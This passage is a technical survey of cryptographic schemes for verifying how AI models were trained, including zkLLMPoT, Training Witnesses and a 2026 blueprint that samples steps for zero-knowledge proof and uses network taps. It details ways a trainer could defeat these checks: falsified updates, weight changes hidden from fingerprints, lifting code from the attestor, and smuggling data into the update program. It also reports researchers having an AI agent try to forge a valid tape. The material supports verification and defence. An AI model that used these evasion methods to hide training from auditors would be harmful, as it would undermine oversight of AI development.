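hₜ₊₁ = H(hₜ ∥ H(Δₜ) ∥ ηₜ ∥ metaₜ),

where ∥ joins two strings, Δₜ is the update, ηₜ the learning rate, and metaₜ the details of the step and its batch. The second definition gives a hash chain that fixes the whole history, but a verifier who receives only the final weights cannot recompute its last value. A complete protocol needs both hashes and a proof that they belong to the same model.

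### zkLLMPoT: proving a result instead of a run

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every gradient of a large language model with current techniques. Their zkLLMPoT gives up the history of the run and certifies how well the finished model performs. The verifier first chooses a measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable values. The trainer then commits to the weights θ. Only after that does the verifier choose the test sequences S, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer computes a score v and proves that

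v = L(f_θ(S)),

where f_θ is the committed model and L the chosen measure.

The proof contains no gradients or optimizer, so the work of proving does not depend on the length of training. For a model with 13 billion weights, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 131 seconds and verification less than half a second. They added up times measured for each operation separately, on synthetic numbers of the right dimensions, and did not time a complete proof for a real model. The trainer must also commit to the weights beforehand, which takes a little over two minutes per billion weights.

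The score can be informative. Liang and colleagues cite a published case in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A verifier could confirm an improvement of that size without seeing the weights. But a stolen model or one trained on forbidden data would pass the same test. zkLLMPoT certifies a property of the chain's final state but none of the links leading to it. Its name, which stands for a proof of training, therefore overstates what the system proves, and the paper cautions against reading the certificate as evidence of a model's provenance or safety.

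### Fixed-point proofs and floating-point training

Developers train large models in floating-point arithmetic, but the systems above prove computations in fixed-point arithmetic. The difference matters most for very small numbers. Akgül and colleagues keep 14 binary digits after the point by default, so any number below about 0.00003 rounds to zero. Their optimizer settings include a constant of 0.00000001, which is below that threshold but which ordinary floating-point software can represent.

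Computing the same training steps in fixed point produces slightly different weights from normal training. The proof certifies the fixed-point model, which the developer can release, and the loss of quality may be small. In tests by Melissaris and colleagues, fixed-point XGBoost stayed within 1 per cent of the ordinary version's accuracy. In tests by Akgül and colleagues, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, rose by 2 to 3 per cent. These results provide little evidence about full-scale pre-training, in which small numerical errors have much longer to build up. Another option is to prove the GPU's own arithmetic, which one 2026 proposal would do inside a virtual machine.

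The statement that Akgül and colleagues prove also lets each new weight differ from the exact update by a set amount. This tolerance allows for rounding and for an approximate version of softmax, a function that language models use to turn scores into proportions. Although the cryptography is exact, it proves only that each update is approximately correct, so errors can accumulate over a run, as they can in Proof-of-Learning.

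*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lets both parties compute approximately and still prove that the output is close to the exact answer. Earlier systems prove that a rounded computation is correct, without bounding how far its result is from the exact answer. For a computation C with input x and claimed output y, the paper sets two thresholds, Δ₀ < Δ. The verifier always accepts an honest trainer if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀ and very probably rejects any trainer if |y − C(x)| > Δ. With thresholds of 0.001 and 0.1, for example, an honest trainer's error of 0.0005 is accepted, an error of 0.2 is almost certainly rejected, and an error of 0.05 may be accepted or rejected.

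Ordinary sumcheck cannot do this because it relies on exact equality in a finite field, where a false polynomial rarely matches the true one at a random point. Approximate numbers can be close without being equal. A cheating trainer that halves its error in each of ten rounds makes it about a thousand times smaller, perhaps small enough to pass the last check. Bitan and colleagues found a way to control this shrinking error for sumcheck alone, also in 2026. To extend the method to a computation with many layers, Das and colleagues take all their random values from the unit circle in the complex plane, where they can bound the errors. They set the thresholds by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output stays detectable at every stage.

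The result is a theorem about layered computations made of additions and multiplications. A training step also contains operations such as softmax, which the trainer would have to approximate. The precision the theorem requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. A run treated as one long computation has at least one layer per step, so the values in a 100,000-step run would need an enormous number of digits. The method looks more promising for single steps, but the verifier would then face the problem of accumulated errors again.

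### Trusted setup and recursion depth

Some proof systems add a trusted root of their own. KZG, a popular polynomial commitment, needs public parameters generated from a secret number. Anyone who keeps the secret can open a commitment to any value, and so prove false statements. To prevent this, many participants usually hold a ceremony in which each contributes part of the secret and then deletes that part. The parameters are safe if at least one participant deletes their part. Rival states could each take part and trust their own deletion, but a verifier who arrives later has to trust that at least one participant did the same.

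Akgül and colleagues offer KZG as an option for checking quotas. Liang and colleagues use a different commitment whose parameters contain no such secret, but its proofs are larger, at 17 to 20 mebibytes for the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. With any commitment, the verifier also relies on the proof software having no flaws.

In a recursive proof, the chance of a false proof at each step adds up, but the total is small enough that it hardly matters. Liang and colleagues calculate that their proof of one forward pass has about 127 bits of security, meaning that a forgery succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁷. If every step of a 100,000-step run had the same security, the total probability would be about 2⁻¹¹⁰.

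The larger loss comes from the way cryptographers prove that recursive systems are sound. The proof uses an extractor, an algorithm that can recover the hidden weights and data from any trainer able to make a valid proof. With recursion, the extractor first recovers the previous proof, then repeats the procedure on that proof, and so on back to the start. If each level doubles the extractor's running time, 100 levels multiply it by about 10³⁰. The theorem then no longer applies to a real trainer with limited computing power, and a chain like Kaizen's would have 100,000 levels. The verifier must therefore also assume that security holds at depths the theorem does not cover, although this gap does not give anyone a way to forge a deep proof.

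Joining proofs in pairs makes the recursion much shallower, so a run of 100,000 steps has 17 levels. If the extractor's time doubles at each level, it grows by a factor of about 131,000 overall, which a system with enough spare security can tolerate.

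## Training Witnesses: a signed record of every update

Zero-knowledge proofs of every step take too long for large models, and an outside verifier can replay training only if it has the data, the weights and enough GPUs. Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma presented in September 2026, moves the replays onto the trainer's own machines. A program running alongside the training writes a signed record of each update, immediately replays about 1 per cent of them and records the results. The verifier reads the finished chain of records, called a tape, and doesn't need to run any training steps.

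Liu and Sharma designed the system for science rather than arms control. They note that one leading machine-learning conference received 60,000 submissions in 2026, far too many for reviewers to repeat the training behind them. An author with a tape could show that a model was trained only on the stated data and not on the test questions. A state hiding a forbidden run is a stronger opponent than a researcher tempted to inflate a score, so safeguards adequate for a leaderboard may be too weak for a treaty.

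### Three parties and one trusted component

| Party | Role | What the verifier assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Runs the training and controls the script, data, memory and storage | It may cheat, but cannot break standard cryptography |
| Recording program | Runs beside the trainer, writes the tape and performs the replays | It may collude with the trainer, except for one component, the attestor |
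| Verifier | Checks the tape and knows the full starting state | It is honest |

The attestor is software obfuscated so heavily that, in theory, the trainer cannot read or alter it. It derives the signing keys, supplies the secret values used in the random draws, and measures the rest of the software. The replays run on the trainer's machines, so the verifier's only reason to trust them is that the attestor certifies them.

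*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) does not use an attestor. After the trainer has recorded a whole fine-tuning run and sealed the records, an outside auditor draws the steps to check and replays them from stored checkpoints. The trainer therefore has to keep full checkpoints and show them to the auditor along with the data. Donaghy and colleagues' model, OPEN-1B, is even more open, since anyone can replay any step. In Training Witnesses, the trainer overwrites each state soon after using it, so the steps have to be drawn and replayed during the run, on a machine that the trainer controls.

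### The root record

The tape opens with a root record, which fixes the terms of the run before training starts.

| Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nonce (a random number used once) | Ties the tape to a single registered attempt |
| Configuration | Sets the share of updates to replay, the size of the fingerprints and similar choices |
| Hash of the starting weights and optimizer state | Lets the verifier confirm that the run began from the state it knows |
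| Hash of the update program | Fixes the rule f |
| First verification key | Starts the series of keys that sign the later records |
| Signature by a stable root key | Shows that a recognised attestor opened the session |

The root record also holds session details such as the time and the software version. The verifier's trusted roots are the stable key and the starting state. The tape gives no information about what the starting weights had already learned.

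The nonce prevents a trainer from falsifying updates, waiting to see whether the draw picks one, and restarting if it does. The verifier registers one attempt for each nonce and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that restarting would be impractical anyway, because at a 1 per cent replay rate it would take about 100 full runs to get one in which no false update is replayed. That figure fits a run with about 460 false updates. With only ten, a run would escape detection 90 per cent of the time, so the registration rule is the main protection against restarting.

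The machine-learning libraries JAX and PyTorch can already export a training step as a self-contained program whose only changing inputs are the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. The system uses this export as its update program. The recording program measures the size of the exported file, signs it and reloads it for every replay. The size matters because a program that contained the training data would not need the batches. The verifier sees only the program's hash, so the trainer can keep its method private. However, a size limit that excludes a large dataset may still leave room for a few hundred short passages, and a verifier worried about that little data would need to inspect the program itself.

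The second record contains two measurements, one of the recording program's binary file and one of the Python code running around it. Each record after that describes one update.

### One update in five entries

The recording program builds each update record in a fixed order. The right-hand column shows the false second step of the toy run, in which the trainer declared a batch of 4 but trained on 12, leaving the weight at 12.

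| Order | Entry | False step 2 of the toy run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before the update, and hashes of the batch | Weight 12, batch 4 |
| 2 | Fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state after the update | Weight 12 |
| 3 | The draw that decides whether to replay | Suppose the draw selects this update |
| 4 | The result of the replay, if there is one | The replay gives 8, not 12 |
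| 5 | A commitment to the full checkpoint, if the trainer wants to release it | None |

The draw is a number x between 0 and 1, computed from the nonce ν, the previous record τᵢ₋₁ and the first two entries:

x = PRNG(H(ν, τᵢ₋₁, beforeᵢ, afterᵢ)).

PRNG is a public pseudorandom generator. The recording program replays the update if x is at most the chosen rate, which was 0.01 in the main experiments.

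If the draw came before the second entry, the trainer would know which 99 per cent of updates would go unchecked and could falsify them without risk.

The order alone would not be enough if the trainer could compute the hash itself. It could then prepare a false result, check whether the draw selects it and, if so, change one weight slightly and try again. At a 1 per cent rate, it would rarely need a second attempt. The hash therefore includes a secret that the attestor supplies and replaces after each use, so the trainer gets one draw per update.

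In a replay, the recording program runs the committed update program on the earlier state and the declared batch. It compares the resulting weight fingerprint and complete optimizer state with the trainer's. It also picks one weight at random and writes both versions of it on the tape. For checkpoints, the program likewise commits before drawing a sample. It hashes every weight in the checkpoint, then uses that hash to choose a few positions and records their values.

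A replay needs the old state, which ordinary training overwrites to save GPU memory. The system copies the optimizer state to the computer's main memory while the GPU runs the next calculation, and recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones. Because of rounding, subtraction may not restore the old weights exactly, so an honest replay that starts from them could differ slightly from the original, and the comparison would need some tolerance.

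The trainer can save time by copying the optimizer state only once every N updates. If the draw picks an update between copies, the program replays from the last copy. If a copy takes as long as replaying one update and the draw selects 1 per cent of updates, Liu and Sharma's formula gives a best interval of about 14 updates. Copying and extra replaying together then take about a seventh of the time needed to copy the state at every update.

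### Joining one update to the next

Let F be the fingerprint of the weights and G the hash of the optimizer state. To confirm that each update begins where the last one ended, the verifier checks for every pair of neighbouring records that

Fᵢ(after) = Fᵢ₊₁(before) and Gᵢ(after) = Gᵢ₊₁(before).

In the toy run, record 1 ends with a weight of 12, so record 2 must begin with 12. The second equality prevents anyone from swapping the optimizer state between updates.

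The system draws new secret random numbers for the optimizer hash at each boundary between updates, then discards them. One round of the hash gives two different states the same value with probability at most one half, so T rounds miss a substitution with probability at most about 2⁻ᵀ, or about one in a billion for thirty rounds.

The weight fingerprint cannot use discarded secrets, because a verifier who later receives the finished model has to recompute the fingerprint and find it on the tape. Its settings are public, so a trainer could construct different weights with the same fingerprint. If the trainer swapped in those weights between two updates, the fingerprints would still match, and replaying either update would not reveal the swap. Liu and Sharma rule this out with an axiom in their proof, which assumes that the attestor makes each update start from the same block of memory that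 the previous one produced. The continuity of the weights therefore depends on the attestor as well as on the equality above.

Signatures protect the records after the recording program has written them. Each record contains its own contents uᵢ, the hash of the previous record, the next verification key vkᵢ₊₁ and a signature σᵢ:

τᵢ = (uᵢ, H(τᵢ₋₁), vkᵢ₊₁, σᵢ).

The attestor signs record i with the secret key skᵢ, which it uses only once. It derives the next pair of keys from a hash of the old secret key,

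(skᵢ₊₁, vkᵢ₊₁) = KeyGen(H(skᵢ)),

and retires the old one. The verifier starts from the key in the root record and learns each later key from a record that it has already checked.

To rewrite an old record, a trainer would need the expired signing keys as well as new hashes, and it cannot recover those keys from the current one because the hash is one-way. This protects only past records, since anyone who steals the current key can derive the later ones. As with a plain hash chain, the trainer can also send each record to the verifier during the run.

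### A fingerprint made of weighted sums

Hashing billions of weights before and after each update would slow training down considerably. The weight fingerprint is a summary that takes less computation. It consists of a few weighted sums of the entries in each row of a weight matrix, using multipliers that are drawn at random and then fixed. Each set of multipliers is called a direction, and computing the sums is called projecting the row onto the directions.

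For example, suppose a matrix has the rows (2, 1, 0, 3) and (1, 4, 2, 1), and the two directions are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−3, −1, 1, 3). Weighting the entries of each row by each direction gives the sums 6 and 2 for the first row, and 8 and −2 for the second. The fingerprint holds these four numbers in place of the eight weights. Training Witnesses also scales each direction to length one, which would only add square roots here. The table shows what happens when a trainer alters the first row.

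| Change to the first row | New row | Sums | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0, 3) | 6 and 2 | – |
| One weight: +1 | (3, 1, 0, 3) | 7 and −1 | Yes |
| Two weights: +1, −1 | (3, 0, 0, 3) | 6 and 0 | Yes |
| Three weights: +1, −2, +1 | (3, −1, 1, 3) | 6 and 2 | No |

To stay hidden, a change must leave both sums the same, which gives two equations. If the trainer alters only one or two weights, the only solution is no change at all, but with three weights a real change is possible. In general, with l random directions, a hidden change must satisfy l equations, so it has to alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. If the system had instead recorded l individual weights from each row, a trainer could have altered a single unrecorded weight undetected.

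This is why a replay also compares one weight chosen at random. A hidden change in the toy matrix alters at least three of the eight weights, so the comparison detects it with probability at least 3/8. In a large model with 21 directions and rows of 2,048 weights, a hidden change to one row might alter only 22 weights out of two billion, and a single random comparison would almost certainly miss it. Liu and Sharma's soundness theorem depends on the number of altered weights, so its guarantee is weak when a hidden change alters only a few, although such a change may also do little to the model.

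For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, 21 directions reduce 4.2 million weights to about 43,000 sums, which the system hashes to a single short value. Two hashes match only if the underlying sums are identical, but the experiments treat two fingerprints as equal if their sums agree to about one part in 100,000. A verifier with different hardware would therefore need the sums as well as their hash.

### Searching the record for a passage

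Each update record contains two kinds of hash for its batch. A cryptographic hash fixes the batch as a whole, and a series of rolling hashes makes it searchable. The configuration sets a window length L, the shortest passage that counts as a sample. For every run of L consecutive tokens d₁, …, d_L, the system computes

h = d₁a^(L−1) + d₂a^(L−2) + … + d_L mod p,

where a is a fixed base and p a large prime. With a = 10, L = 3 and p = 97, the tokens 4, 1, 5, 2 contain the windows 415 and 152, whose hashes are 27 and 55. The system can update the hash as the window moves along, by removing the first token, multiplying by ten and adding the next token, so long texts are quick to process.

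To find out whether a model trained on a particular test question, the verifier hashes the question's windows in the same way and looks for them on the tape. A match is strong evidence that the batches contained the passage. If no record contains a match, the passage was not in the declared batches, and the replays give some assurance that the model did not learn from anything else. The memorization tests of Choi and colleagues cannot support a claim that a passage was absent. According to Liu and Sharma, a verifier with both the model and the training data can detect undeclared data and false claims that data was left out. With the final model alone, it can detect only undeclared data.

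The search finds only exact copies. It misses translated or paraphrased questions, and questions in which the trainer has changed a token in every window.

The rolling hashes, as Liu and Sharma define them, would reveal the text, although they describe the tape as preserving privacy. In the example, ten times the first window minus the second is 4150 − 152 = 3998, or 1000 × 4 − 2. Only the first token, 4, and the newest, 2, remain. The same cancellation happens with remainders. Their test model has a vocabulary of 100,288 tokens, so a computer could try each possible first token and check whether the newest token it implies is in the vocabulary. If the prime is large enough, usually only one pair fits. Passing each rolling hash through an ordinary cryptographic hash would prevent this subtraction and still allow searches, but anyone could still test a guess at a whole window.

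A public leaderboard uses the same search. Trainers stream their tapes to a website, which checks them on arrival, compares the window hashes with a library of known datasets, and displays each matching dataset's name and share of the text. The site keeps each run's hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one. Trainers can also record the inputs and outputs of an evaluation, but the site does not check the scoring.

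### Costs and attacks in the experiments

Liu and Sharma trained GPT-style language models with between 100 million and 2.02 billion weights, splitting the largest across two H100 GPUs, and replayed 1 per cent of the updates. Recording increased training time by at most 19 per cent and GPU memory use by at most 11 per cent, so a 30-day run would take less than 36 days. These figures are for a setting in which the GPUs often wait for each other's data, which gives the system time to do its copying. On a single fully occupied GPU, the share of the chip's computing power that went into training fell by less than 3 per cent.

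The overhead is far below that of Verde or OPEN-1B, largely because the replay runs on the same hardware as the original update. Results only have to be repeatable on one machine, so the trainer does not need slow arithmetic that gives identical bits on every kind of GPU. In a short test with 100 million weights, the training loss was identical with and without recording. The overhead has not been tested on a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

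Checking a tape also takes little compute. The verifier reads it once from start to finish on a single processor core, and the memory it needs does not grow with the tape. The tape's length grows with the number of updates and the size of the model.

| Attack | What the trainer changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Replaced, added or removed sequences, spread evenly over the run | Near-certain detection at amounts known to poison models |
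| Random tampering | Random weights throughout a 100-million-weight model | Near-certain detection |
| Targeted tampering | One part of the model at a time, by 0.001 to 10 per cent | Missed changes had almost no effect on the model's predictions |
| Optimized tampering | Weights adjusted to keep the fingerprint the same | Every altered model shown was detected |

In the data tests, the detection rates closely matched the theory. A rival method that copies the full state at every step and replays a sample was much slower. The even spread of the changes matters because each affected update is another chance for the random draw to catch the fraud. A trainer could instead use Berghoff's trick to fit many secret training steps into one recorded update, because the tape records only the states before and after it. Replaying that update would expose the fraud, but if only 1 per cent of updates are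 replayed, there is a 99 per cent chance that it never will be.

The last attack in the table tests the fingerprint most directly. The directions are visible on the tape, so a trainer could finish an honest run and then look for different weights that fit it. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million weights, using ordinary text and a set of target sequences, each 64 tokens long. An optimizer adjusted the weights to minimize

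D(ordinary) − λD(target) + fingerprint error,

where D measures how far the model's predictions have moved and λ sets the importance of the target. A low score means that the model behaves normally on ordinary text, behaves differently on the target and keeps nearly the same fingerprint. After each adjustment, they also removed any part of the change that the fingerprint could see. The fingerprint still exposed every altered model in the results, and large changes on the target went together with damage to ordinary predictions.

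In exact arithmetic, any change that survives that removal would be invisible, so the detections probably come from rounding errors in the attack, which a more careful attacker might reduce. With 21 directions and rows of 2,048 weights, there are 2,027 independent ways to alter each row without changing its sums. The experiment shows that a straightforward attack fails, and Liu and Sharma claim only security against "trivial offline nullspace attacks". For a released checkpoint, the full hash of the weights also protects the verifier, because a trainer cannot alter the model later and still match the hash.

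### Keeping the attestor out of the trainer's hands

The attestor uses white-box cryptography, which is designed to hide a secret key inside software that an attacker can run, copy and examine. Liu and Sharma make the engineering assumption that the trainer cannot imitate the attestor, reuse its code elsewhere, or modify it without invalidating the tape. If this assumption fails, a trainer could sign replays that never took place.

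An attacker can defeat such software without extracting the key, by copying the working code and having it sign whatever they like. Cryptographers call this code lifting. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) warns that a scheme that resists only key extraction might offer no security at all.

Public contests suggest that keys hidden in software are hard to protect. *How Not to Protect Your IP* reports that a 2021 contest invited programmers to hide a key for ECDSA, a common type of digital signature, and attackers broke every entry within two days. The organisers repeated the challenge in 2024, and the most successful attackers broke 46 of the submitted programs, according to the WhibOx (2024) scoreboard. The comparison with the attestor is inexact because contestants had to publish their source code, while the attestor runs inside an obfuscated virtual machine and changes its session keys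 after every record. But the root key that certifies each session stays the same, so it would be a valuable target.

Liu and Sharma tested their protection by giving an AI agent, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and asking it to produce a valid tape for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit and do not claim that the protection is complete. One failed attempt by one agent is weak evidence that the protection would hold, especially against a laboratory that could assign many agents and experts to the task for months.

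The attestor's environment is also exposed, because the recording program shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, which might try to replace a function the program uses. The program therefore checks its functions for changes at every call, bans certain risky operations and requires that it be loaded before other libraries. Liu and Sharma call this a best-effort defence. Their threat model gives the trainer "full user-level control" of the training process, but a developer that owns the machines also controls the operating system and the GPU drivers, which can alter what an ordinary program reads from memory.

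The slower alternative is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, which runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that it executed every instruction correctly. The formal proofs for Training Witnesses assume an attestor secured by a zkVM, while the working system and its timings use the obfuscated one. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos et al., 2025) found that programs that normally finish in milliseconds took seconds to hours in two leading zkVMs. These machines also have to imitate floating-point arithmetic with other instructions, which takes much more computation. A zkVM might manage the attestor's hashing and bookkeeping, but replaying a large model's training step inside one would take far too long. If the replay stayed on the GPU, the verifier would need some other reason to believe that the numbers reaching the zkVM came from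 that replay.

A zkVM also depends on correct software. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) described a tool that runs the same program on many zkVMs and looks for disagreements. zkSecurity reported that the tool's first tests found seven bugs across three systems and reproduced a known soundness flaw in a fourth, RISC Zero.

Replacing the attestor with a zkVM would create another problem, because a zkVM hides nothing from whoever runs it. A trainer running one could read the secret that makes the draws unpredictable and search for a false update that escapes replay. The randomness would then have to come from outside the trainer's machines, after the trainer had committed to each update. The full protocol of Xia and colleagues gets its randomness from a public beacon, but it needs only one value, after the run has ended. Training Witnesses would need a new value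 for every update, or would have to keep its old states until the next value arrived.

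## A 2026 blueprint for verifying frontier pre-training

The attestor in Training Witnesses must stay secure against the trainer, who owns the machine it runs on. A zero-knowledge proof needs no such component, but proving every step of a large run would take far too much computation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the trainer commits to every step but proves only a random sample, while devices the verifier trusts watch the traffic between the trainer's servers.

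The design covers only the pre-training of dense models. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and dense models use all their weights on every token. Peigné and colleagues start with dense pre-training because it is the simplest case, takes the largest share of training computation, and produces the weights that every later version of a model builds on. Nobody has built the system yet, but the researchers measured part of the slowdown on a small model and estimated the rest for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on 16,384 H100 GPUs.

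### The initial commitment and the genesis proof

Before training, the trainer publishes one hash:

h = H(H(A) ∥ R(D) ∥ R(W₀)).

R stands for a Merkle root, D for the dataset and W₀ for the starting weights. A is a specification of one complete training step. It lists every operation in every layer, the precision of the numbers, the order in which the GPUs add them, the messages the servers exchange, the optimizer, and the random seeds that determine the order of the data.

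The trainer keeps A private. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training do not normally hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the public proof or the program that checks it encodes the procedure. In the blueprint, one public checking program works for every model and takes A as a secret input. An outsider could infer the number of layers and the rough size of the model, but little else.

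The checking program accepts only operations from a fixed list. This should block an attack that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes for ordinary replays. In that attack, the trainer submits "training" code that copies finished weights out of specially prepared data. The code would replay perfectly, even though no learning had taken place.

The genesis proof ties the trainer's declared plan to a real computation. After the trainer publishes h, the verifier picks random positions in the dataset. The trainer assembles those examples into a batch and runs one full training step on them from W₀. It then proves that each example sits at the requested position in the committed dataset, that the step followed A, and that the result is W₁, the first link in the chain.

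In the toy run, the committed data are 8, 4, 6 and 3, and the weight starts at 16. If the verifier picks the third position, the trainer must prove that the number there is 6 and that the rule takes the weight from 16 to 11. The trainer could not have prepared this step in advance, because it did not know which position the verifier would pick. A trainer whose software does something different from A will fail, since a full step runs every part of the program.

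The genesis proof covers a single step and does not establish where the starting weights W₀ came from, so the trainer could commit to weights it had already trained for months. Peigné and colleagues leave this problem to a later extension.

### The anchor chain

During the run, the trainer computes Merkle roots for six sets of numbers in each layer: the layer's input and output, and four sets from inside its attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others. For the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, that makes 756 roots per step. A commitment Cₜ covers these, the weights and the optimizer state. A second value, nₜ, is a short tag computed from the network traffic during the step. The anchor chain joins them:

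anchor₀ = H("ANCHOR/INIT" ∥ h)

anchorₜ = H("ANCHOR/LINK" ∥ anchorₜ₋₁ ∥ Cₜ ∥ nₜ ∥ t).

The labels in quotation marks stop anyone from passing off a hash made for one purpose as a hash made for another. The step number t ties each record to its position.

The order of events at the end of the run matters as much as the formula.

1. Before training, the verifier chooses a secret audit seed and publishes a commitment to it.
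2. The trainer publishes its records throughout the run.
3. After the last step T, the verifier signs the terminal anchor, which is anchor_T, together with h and T.
4. The verifier reveals the audit seed, and the trainer checks it against the commitment.
5. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the trainer must prove.

As in OVIG, the trainer must not learn what the verifier will check until the trainer's records are fixed. The early commitment also protects the trainer, because the verifier cannot choose a favorable seed after seeing the records.

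Waiting until the end requires more storage. The terminal anchor fixes the records, but the trainer can prove a sampled step only if it still has the data behind them. One copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, so the blueprint's rolling store of 100 steps fills 81 terabytes. A 100,000-step run would fill 81 petabytes, not counting the optimizer's running averages, which the trainer also needs to prove an update. The trainer could instead keep occasional full checkpoints and replay the steps in between, if the replay matches bit for bit.

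Peigné and colleagues also sketch a version that divides the run into windows. The verifier commits to a separate seed for each window, signs the window's last anchor, reveals the seed, and receives the proofs before the trainer deletes anything. A trainer that cannot produce a sampled record fails, and the verifier doesn't draw a replacement sample. This version would suit the 81-terabyte store, but it still lacks a complete security proof.

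### Watching the traffic between servers

The trainer supplies everything in the chain except the traffic tag. Suppose the toy trainer computes the weights 12, 8, 7 and 5 on a laptop and publishes their hashes at a believable pace while its cluster trains something else. Every link would be correct and every proof would succeed. The claim that the cluster did this computation would still be false, and no proof about the numbers could expose that.

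The blueprint therefore adds evidence from outside the trainer's own records. A frontier model is too large for one server, so many servers train it together and constantly exchange weights and gradients. If the software is deterministic, the declared step produces the same messages every time. A device on the network hashes the messages into a Merkle tree as they pass. When the verifier later samples a number that crossed the network, the trainer must prove that the same number appears in its own records and at the right place in the observed message.

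| | Physical tap | Smart network card |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A passive device that the verifier owns and installs on the cables | A programmable card in the trainer's server, with signed software |
| Why the verifier trusts it | It controls the hardware | The card proves with a built-in key that it is running approved software |
| Main weakness | No open, formally verified device works at the required speed | An attacker could compromise the software or the supply chain |

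The cards could go into existing clusters sooner. Peigné and colleagues see them as a temporary measure and want physical taps everywhere in the long run, because a government might be able to subvert the cards. Their security analysis does not cover a tap that an attacker has compromised or one that colludes with the trainer.

Neither device can monitor what happens inside a server. The GPUs in one server typically exchange data over NVLink, a much faster private connection made by NVIDIA, and large runs often split individual matrix multiplications among those GPUs. Baker and colleagues explain that links between chips are hard to tap because they carry terabytes per second and use proprietary designs. Tapping them would mean modifying some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second, which is more manageable. Storing all of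 that traffic would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, but hashing avoids most of the storage. A tap is also useless if the servers encrypt their messages and the trainer doesn't share the key.

Interpreting the messages is a harder problem. The communication software splits numbers into packets in ways that depend on its settings, and some messages contain partial sums that match nothing in the trainer's records. Without a fixed rule that links each number to its place in a message, the verifier has two sets of hashes that it cannot compare. Peigné and colleagues suggest modifying the communication software, adding a layer that rewrites each message in a standard form for the tap, or persuading NVIDIA to provide a verifiable mode.

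### Proving what the GPU really computed

The blueprint proves the GPU's own floating-point operations, including the rounding, because the proof has to match records and messages from the real run. Kaizen and its successors prove a fixed-point version of training, which would not match them.

GPUs commonly multiply numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format, and add up the products in FP32, a 32-bit format. The proof breaks each number into a sign, an exponent and a whole number. For example, 1.5 is 192 × 2⁻⁷ and 1.25 is 160 × 2⁻⁷. To prove their product, the trainer shows that 192 × 160 = 30,720 and that the exponents add up to −14, which gives 1.875. The result fits in FP32 exactly, so rounding happens only when the GPU adds it to the running total. FP32 keeps 24 binary digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves the total unchanged. The blueprint's proof system would require the GPU's rounded total,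 not the exact sum of 16,777,217.

The proof runs in a zkVM that has these operations built in, rather than emulating them with ordinary instructions. The trainer loads the stored weights, reruns the sampled step on its GPUs, and passes the results to the zkVM. The zkVM checks each number against the committed Merkle roots and recomputes only a random sample of the operations, not the whole step.

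One multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. In one of Llama 3.1 405B's matrix products, each result is a sum of 16,384 products, so proving it takes about 1.5 million equations. The whole matrix has 33.6 million results and would take about 5 × 10¹³. The verifier instead samples k = 4,605 of them, which takes 6.8 × 10⁹. If a fraction f of the results is wrong, the sample misses them all with probability

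(1 − f)ᵏ.

The check almost always catches widespread errors in a matrix but usually misses rare ones. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the probability of missing every error is about 10⁻²⁰, but if one in a million is wrong, it rises to 99.5 per cent.

Sumcheck would cover the entire matrix, but it relies on exact arithmetic. Peigné and colleagues hope that a version for approximate numbers could reduce the computation needed for proving by a factor of 10 to 100.

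For activation functions, a table can list the output for every input, because BF16 has only 65,536 possible values. Attention is harder to check because fast GPU software never stores its intermediate results, so the trainer can't commit to them. The zkVM must recompute each sampled attention output from the start, so the blueprint samples only 500. If 1 per cent of all attention outputs were wrong, the chance of the sample missing all the wrong ones would be about 0.7 per cent.

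The cost estimate also assumes that GPUs add products one at a time and round each sum to the nearest value. Badash and colleagues found that real chips differ in both respects. Each type of chip would need its own version of the proof, and a small mistake in that version would make honest trainers fail verification.

### Costs at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B

The table gives the estimated costs as a share of an assumed training budget of $100 million.

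| Component | Share of budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for software not yet written; a test version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing weights for 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proofs | About 0.3% | Estimate |
| Total | About 2–10% | |

Determinism adds the most overhead. Peigné and colleagues trained Llama 7B on eight H100s in one server, with and without deterministic settings. Determinism slowed training by 1.6 per cent for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent for 4,096 and 8.2 per cent for 8,192. The slowdown comes mostly from computing the gradients of attention, so it would probably be greater for longer sequences. Replaying on the same kind of hardware keeps it far below OPEN-1B's, as it does in Training Witnesses.

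Applying these figures to a model 58 times as large is a large extrapolation. The test divided the weights among the GPUs but did not split individual matrix multiplications, whereas large runs usually do. Splitting them requires the GPUs in a server to add up their partial results at every layer, and the usual software does this deterministically only for small messages. The deterministic settings lost 64 to 89 per cent of the available bandwidth. Peigné and colleagues expect a purpose-built program to avoid most of this loss, but they have not written one.

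The verifier can choose how much of a step the trainer has to prove.

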